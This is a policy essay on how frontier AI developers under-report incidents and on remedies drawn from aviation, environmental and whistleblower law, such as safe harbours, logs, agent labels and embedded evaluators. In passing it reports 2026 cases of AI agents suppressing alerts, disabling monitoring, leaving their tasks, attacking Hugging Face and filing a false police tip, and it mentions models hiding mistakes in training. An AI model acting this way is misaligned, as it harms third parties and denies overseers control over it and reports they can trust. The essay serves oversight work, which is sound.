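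A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Even if the firm was right, officials received an account that omitted what they most needed to know. A prompt report can still be a form of under-reporting, and this one would have counted as a success in a tally of reports received on time.

### Where the information usually stops

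The table gives the commonest failure that the evidence supports in each field.

| Field | Independent count | Share unreported | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | Researchers search intensively for reactions | 94% in the median study | Unclear for mild reactions; for the most severe, staff notice but do not report |
| US hospitals | Reviewers reread patient records | About half of harm missing from hospitals' own systems; 10 of 15 reportable events not sent to the authorities | Staff do not recognise the event as reportable harm |
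| Construction injuries | Insurance claims | About 78% | Someone knows, but the injury does not reach the official log |
| Cyberattacks on public companies | Outsiders discover attacks that companies had withheld | Unknown | The company decides not to disclose, at least in the cases that came to light |

Single scandals don't show what is common in the nuclear or car industry. The Shika case and the false statements about Davis-Besse both involved a decision not to tell the regulator. At GM, departments failed to share information with each other for years before anyone withheld it from the regulator. In the broader Japanese review, 12 power companies admitted 10,646 irregularities, 455 of them at nuclear plants, according to Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Nuclear State and Industry*. But the irregularities were of many kinds, and the companies counted them themselves.

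### How far the figures apply to AI

The 94 percent underreporting rate for drug side effects is a poor forecast for frontier AI. It mostly reflects reporting by individual doctors, who have little time and may doubt that one more report will matter. A frontier developer has lawyers, compliance staff and detailed logs, and a mandatory rule would penalise it for not reporting. Remedies designed for individuals, such as aviation's confidential reporting, would also need to be adapted for companies.

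Unlike doctors, developers can search logs months later for events their staff missed, as Anthropic did. But logs make it easier for a company to know about an incident before anyone else does, so concealment may account for a larger share of what goes unreported. The construction and cyberattack studies suggest that companies fail to report many incidents even when someone inside knows about them. An average rate of underreporting would also mean little, because there are so few frontier developers that one could be responsible for most of the missing reports.

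An authority could measure under-reporting in AI directly by copying the hospital reviews. Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million runs, and reviewers find three reportable events in a random sample of 10,000. This suggests about 3,000 events in total, but with only three found, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 8,800. If the developer has reported 600, it might have left out four-fifths of the events, as the estimate suggests, or almost none. To narrow that range, the authority would need a much larger sample, or one that concentrated on riskier runs.

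It could also compare reports with the amount of use. For eye drops, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared side effects reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found per 10,000 doses used in a monitored group. The AI equivalent might compare reports per million runs with the rate in independent tests. The tests would have to resemble ordinary use, unlike the UK government's tests in July, which ran without the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

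Another method, called capture-recapture, estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose a developer's monitor finds 40 events in a month and outside researchers find 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the researchers' 30 events, or 40 percent. If it catches other events at the same rate, its 40 events are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 100. The two lists contain 58 different events, so 42 would be on neither.

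This estimate is too low if both lists mainly contain the most conspicuous cases. An overlap of 20, for example, would imply a total of only 60. The method also cannot cover events that outsiders cannot see, such as a model hiding its mistakes during training. The authority would depend on the developer's own records for those, and they may be incomplete. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends exploring automatic data collection. This would help if staff could not switch it off or edit the results, since at Shika the people who hid the accident also controlled the records.

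## Making early reporting the better choice

Better counts would show an authority how much it is missing, but they would not give a developer a reason to report. In the simple model of delay, a developer reports sooner if reporting does it less harm, if outsiders are more likely to find the anomaly, or if their finding it would do the developer more harm. US regulators have spent decades trying to make reporting less harmful to those who report, with mixed results.

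### Lowering the cost of reporting

#### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots had little reason to trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends the reporter proof of filing, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, TinyFish's article on evidence rules for AI agents.

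The proof matters if the FAA learns of the error in some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

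A regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so this protection evidently persuades people to file. Some pilots probably file after any doubtful flight to protect themselves, which gives NASA more to read but does little other harm.

The arrangement would suit AI employees better than AI companies. An authority can't hold a model without knowing whose it is, and there are so few frontier developers that it could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. But an engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart. A neutral body could take the engineer's report and pass on the lesson without telling the employer who filed it.

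#### The environmental audit policy

Under a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy from 1995, revised in 2000, a company that finds and discloses its own violation can avoid most of the fine. Environmental fines usually have one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy waives only the first.

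To get the full waiver, the company must have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme rather than through monitoring the law already required. It must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovery and before the government or a plaintiff finds it independently. It must then correct the problem, normally within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of existing orders, and violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit gets a 75 percent reduction in the part of the penalty based on seriousness.

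Suppose a factory saved $300,000 by not installing a filter and would owe another $1 million for the seriousness of the violation. If the EPA catches the violation, the factory pays $1.3 million. If the factory's own audit finds the problem and it meets the other conditions, it pays $300,000. If an employee finds the problem by chance, the factory pays $550,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose theory of self-auditing explains why companies avoid looking for their own violations, later compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement (*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2004). The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned failures to file reports than emissions of pollutants. This is partly because the policy excludes the most harmful violations and those found through required monitoring. But it also fits the suspicion that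 companies confess to paperwork errors and keep quiet about the rest.

Two studies by Short and Toffel are more encouraging. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities which disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less often. That was apparently justified on average, but it gives a company that wants fewer inspections a reason to disclose a trivial violation. Together, the three studies suggest that leniency works best where companies already expect inspections.

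#### Cheap immunity

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it lets companies avoid penalties just by filing a report. For example, a developer might save $2 million by running a hacking test without a monitor. If its agent broke into another company and the developer reported this the next morning, blanket immunity would let it keep the $2 million and pay no fine. It would then have no reason to buy a monitor for the next test.

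An AI safe harbour could follow the EPA's rules, which waive the punishment but take back what the violator saved by not complying. It could also adopt the usual exclusions for deliberate violations, repeated failures with the same cause, and false or incomplete reports. Excluding all reckless conduct would be riskier, because a developer seldom knows in advance whether an official will call its conduct reckless and so could not rely on the protection when deciding whether to report. Guaranteeing reckless developers a partial reduction in the penalty, as the EPA does for violations found by chance, would preserve some incentive to report.

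The EPA's condition denying protection for anything found through legally required monitoring would be a mistake for AI. If the law required developers to monitor their agents, almost nothing they found would be protected.

Some governments would go further and separate reporting from punishment altogether. India's government has favoured this approach in planning a national database of AI incidents. In January 2025 a subcommittee advising its IT ministry recommended that the database not be used for enforcement or to penalise those who report. This should encourage candour, as it has in aviation. But the most capable models are mostly built in the United States and China, as Schwab and colleagues note, so an Indian authority would receive reports mainly from companies that use them. A company that trains a frontier model has more to lose from reporting, and if there is no penalty for silence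 either, it can choose not to report.

#### Reports in court

Many anomalies break no law, so a developer may fear a lawsuit more than a fine. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that some of the evidence against OpenAI came from what it disclosed.

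US law on cyberattacks offers a compromise. A 2022 statute on critical infrastructure requires companies to report attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, but bars courts from admitting those reports, or documents created solely to prepare them, as evidence. It does not protect the underlying facts. Under a similar AI law, a plaintiff could not use the developer's report as evidence but could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. Protection for supporting documents should be limited to those created solely to prepare the report, because a developer might otherwise try to hide an ordinary internal analysis by labelling it a draft report.

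Protecting only official filings would not have helped OpenAI much, because the disclosures in the complaint were public. Such a rule could therefore encourage companies to tell the authority more and the public less.

#### Short first reports

If developers can file a first report and complete it later, they lose their most defensible reason for delay, that the investigation is unfinished. The obvious way to abuse this is to file a vague report on time and treat the duty as fulfilled. The law can discourage this by limiting the safe harbour to the facts the developer has disclosed. Under that rule, Cruise, whose written report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, would have been protected for the collision but not for the dragging. The law should not penalise honest mistakes that the developer corrects promptly, or lawyers will again hold reports until everything is certain.

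### Raising the chance of discovery

#### Logs and labels

Preserved logs make silence riskier because an investigator, a court or a later manager can find what the company ignored. The SAFE proposal, a reporting framework for AI agents backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence to keep after a reportable event. According to TinyFish, these include prompts, execution records, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish adds that such a list determines which events can be seen, since nobody can later reconstruct what the developer did not record.

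A duty to keep evidence after an event can't take effect until the developer notices the event. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, so a policy of deleting logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence four months before the incident was found. Keeping full logs for two years would be safer for internal tests, where the data belong mostly to the developer. For customers' conversations, long retention creates a privacy risk, so a shorter period or a sample might have to do.

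Labelling every request from a developer's agents with a link to the developer would help victims. With such labels, Hugging Face could have asked the right company for help within hours. An agent that ignores its instructions may also drop its label, so equipment outside the agent's control should attach it. The label also needs a cryptographic signature, or a criminal could blame an attack on somebody else's agents. To protect trade secrets, the label could show only a code that the authority can trace.

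#### Employees

Employees are well placed to discover what a company hides. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) that employees revealed about 17 percent of the frauds at large US companies that outsiders or staff brought to light. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although the industries also differ in other ways.

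California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who noticed a false police tip would not be covered, partly because their job does not involve managing these risks and partly because one false tip is not a catastrophic risk.

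Independent evaluators are not on that list of recipients either, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever side is right, an employee who watched the episode would hesitate to tell an evaluator about an anomaly.

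The remedy is to protect any employee who reports an anomaly in good faith to the authority or to an evaluator the authority recognises. Rewards would help too, but larger fines would be needed to fund them. US securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, which is little to someone with millions in company shares. Rewards can also tempt employees to let a problem grow before reporting it. Paying only those who reported internally first, or who had good reason not to, would reduce that temptation.

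Researchers outside the company need less from the law. They found many of the 2026 cases without special access, mainly because one scanning service kept public records. Legislators could protect good-faith searches of such records from lawsuits and require developers to answer a credible finding within a few days. The protection would have to exclude anyone who published victims' data or exploited a weakness they found.

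#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could see anomalies while a model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation group and stands to gain from embedded evaluation, but one of the two models involved was unreleased, which supports its argument.

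Anthropic has gone further, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was a questionable choice for an independent role, because the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

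METR, a nonprofit, is a better test of the pledge. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's fullest arrangement with the OpenAI one whose terms are best known. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

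| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the employees, and may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
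| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

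The other OpenAI agreements cover narrower subjects. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

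OpenAI's programme is useful, but it does not yet give evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. An employee who has not been pre-approved can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy the voluntary White House accord of September, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's earlier promise.

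Anthropic has kept its promise for one evaluator, METR, the only one with the highest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish. The exclusion of privileged information could also matter more than it appears to, because if the company's lawyers run an incident investigation, even an evaluator working in the company's offices might be unable to read the analysis of the anomaly.

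The greatest weakness of these arrangements for a reporting rule is that they mainly produce published assessments, and two reports in four months are too slow to start a hold. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents, and a law could give them the right to notify the authority the same day, without the developer's consent. It should also prevent the developer from choosing or dismissing an evaluator on its own. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to check, according to MeriTalk. That would help only if officials also received the findings, since a board preparing a share offering has its own reasons to wait.

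### Raising the cost of silence

A fixed fine for late reporting provides no incentive to report once the deadline has passed, because further delay doesn't increase the fine. Daily penalties avoid this problem. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, they can exceed $100,000 a day for each violation.

A daily penalty encourages early reporting, but it can discourage a developer that is already late from reporting at all. After 100 days at $100,000 a day, a developer that comes forward owes $10 million. If it expects a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the expected penalty for staying silent is about $2 million, before counting any further delay. Capping the total and halving it for developers that report before they are discovered would give late developers more reason to come forward.

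California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how weak ordinary fines can be. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the fines would total $200,000. A court might count many more violations, but the demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them are a greater threat to the company.

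Personal certification puts executives at risk of losing their careers or going to prison over a false statement. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison. An executive at an AI company could similarly certify that the company has reported every reportable anomaly it knows about. But an executive who must vouch for what the company knows may prefer it to know less, so the certificate should also state which agents the company monitored and when its monitors were out of service.

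An ordinary hold weakens the incentive to report early, and a longer hold for concealed anomalies restores it. The longer hold is also justified on safety grounds, because officials need more time to check the records of a company that has misled them. But if many anomalies stay secret, it would have to be several times as long as an ordinary hold, perhaps 100 days instead of 20. Freezing a company's main model for that long is a severe punishment, and the company should get a hearing first. Officials could also abuse the power by treating an honest failure to notice an anomaly as concealment.

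### The GovAI brief and its predecessor

Many of these remedies appear in a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, a research organisation, in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* starts from the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

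1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

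The first two are the most important because they determine whether silence breaks a rule at all, and a safe harbour does little for a company with no duty to report. The fourth and fifth make discovery more likely, and the third would help to expose a misleading report. Piloting a safe harbour before writing it into permanent law is sensible, given the EPA's experience. An authority could check after a year whether the reports concerned agents that had left their tasks or mostly trivial errors.

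The list does not require developers to pause training after reporting a problem. The seventh recommendation comes closest, but a developer could promise a repair and keep training while working on it. Requiring a pause would make the safe harbour more important, because each report would place a greater burden on the developer.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which governments would receive nearly everything, including details of training, while other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards. Rivals would thus learn from an incident report what a model had done but not how its developer had built it. Developers would be anonymous to one another where possible, though not to the government. Only developers that contributed information would receive any.

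This last condition gives developers a reason to join a voluntary system, but it could leave the least cooperative company unaware of a fault in its own models, and a mandatory rule would not need it. The proposal's bond is more useful. Developers would pay it in advance and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. Under a mandatory rule, a developer that hid an anomaly could forfeit the bond, and the authority would already hold the money.

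Kolt and colleagues also suggested legal safe harbours modelled on environmental and financial ones, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The voluntary version of their proposal depended on developers' goodwill, and the events of 2026 have weakened the case for relying on that goodwill.

### A workable combination

A reporting scheme could require developers to keep logs of internal tests for two years and label their agents' traffic. Once a person confirmed that an agent had left its task, the developer would have 72 hours to send a short report, and the affected model would stay frozen until the authority responded. In return, the developer would not be fined for what it disclosed unless it had acted deliberately or recklessly, though it would have to give up any money it saved by not having safeguards. Courts could use the facts in the report as evidence, but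 not the report itself. Employees and embedded evaluators would be allowed to tell the authority directly.

A developer that misses the reporting deadline pays a capped daily fine, which is halved if the developer reports the behaviour before anyone else finds out. If outsiders expose the developer first, it loses the discount, forfeits its bond and faces a longer hold.

Even this might not be enough just before a launch, when the company gains most from waiting. The executive's certificate should therefore be due before every major release, so that the executive faces the personal risk at that point.

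Several parts of the scheme conflict. Evaluators need employees to speak freely, but employees may say less if any conversation could lead to an official report. The evaluator could report the event without naming its source, though in a team of five the manager may guess who it was. Victims also have a claim to information that the developer wants to keep confidential. The Philadelphia police needed to know at once that their tip was false, whatever protection Anthropic might have wanted. A safe harbour should therefore require prompt notice to the people affected and preserve their right to compensation.

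The hardest conflict is between confidentiality and public accountability. If every report stays secret, the public can't tell whether the authority is careful or approves whatever it receives. But developers will write their reports for journalists and plaintiffs if all of them are made public. Annual anonymised figures, which the three state laws provide for, protect candour but don't help customers judge a particular company. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short notice within about 90 days that names the developer, describes what the model did and states whether the report was on time. The causes, the weaknesses and the names of employees would stay confidential for longer. Reporting would still hurt a developer's reputation, so the authority would have to make sure that developers caught hiding an anomaly fared worse.
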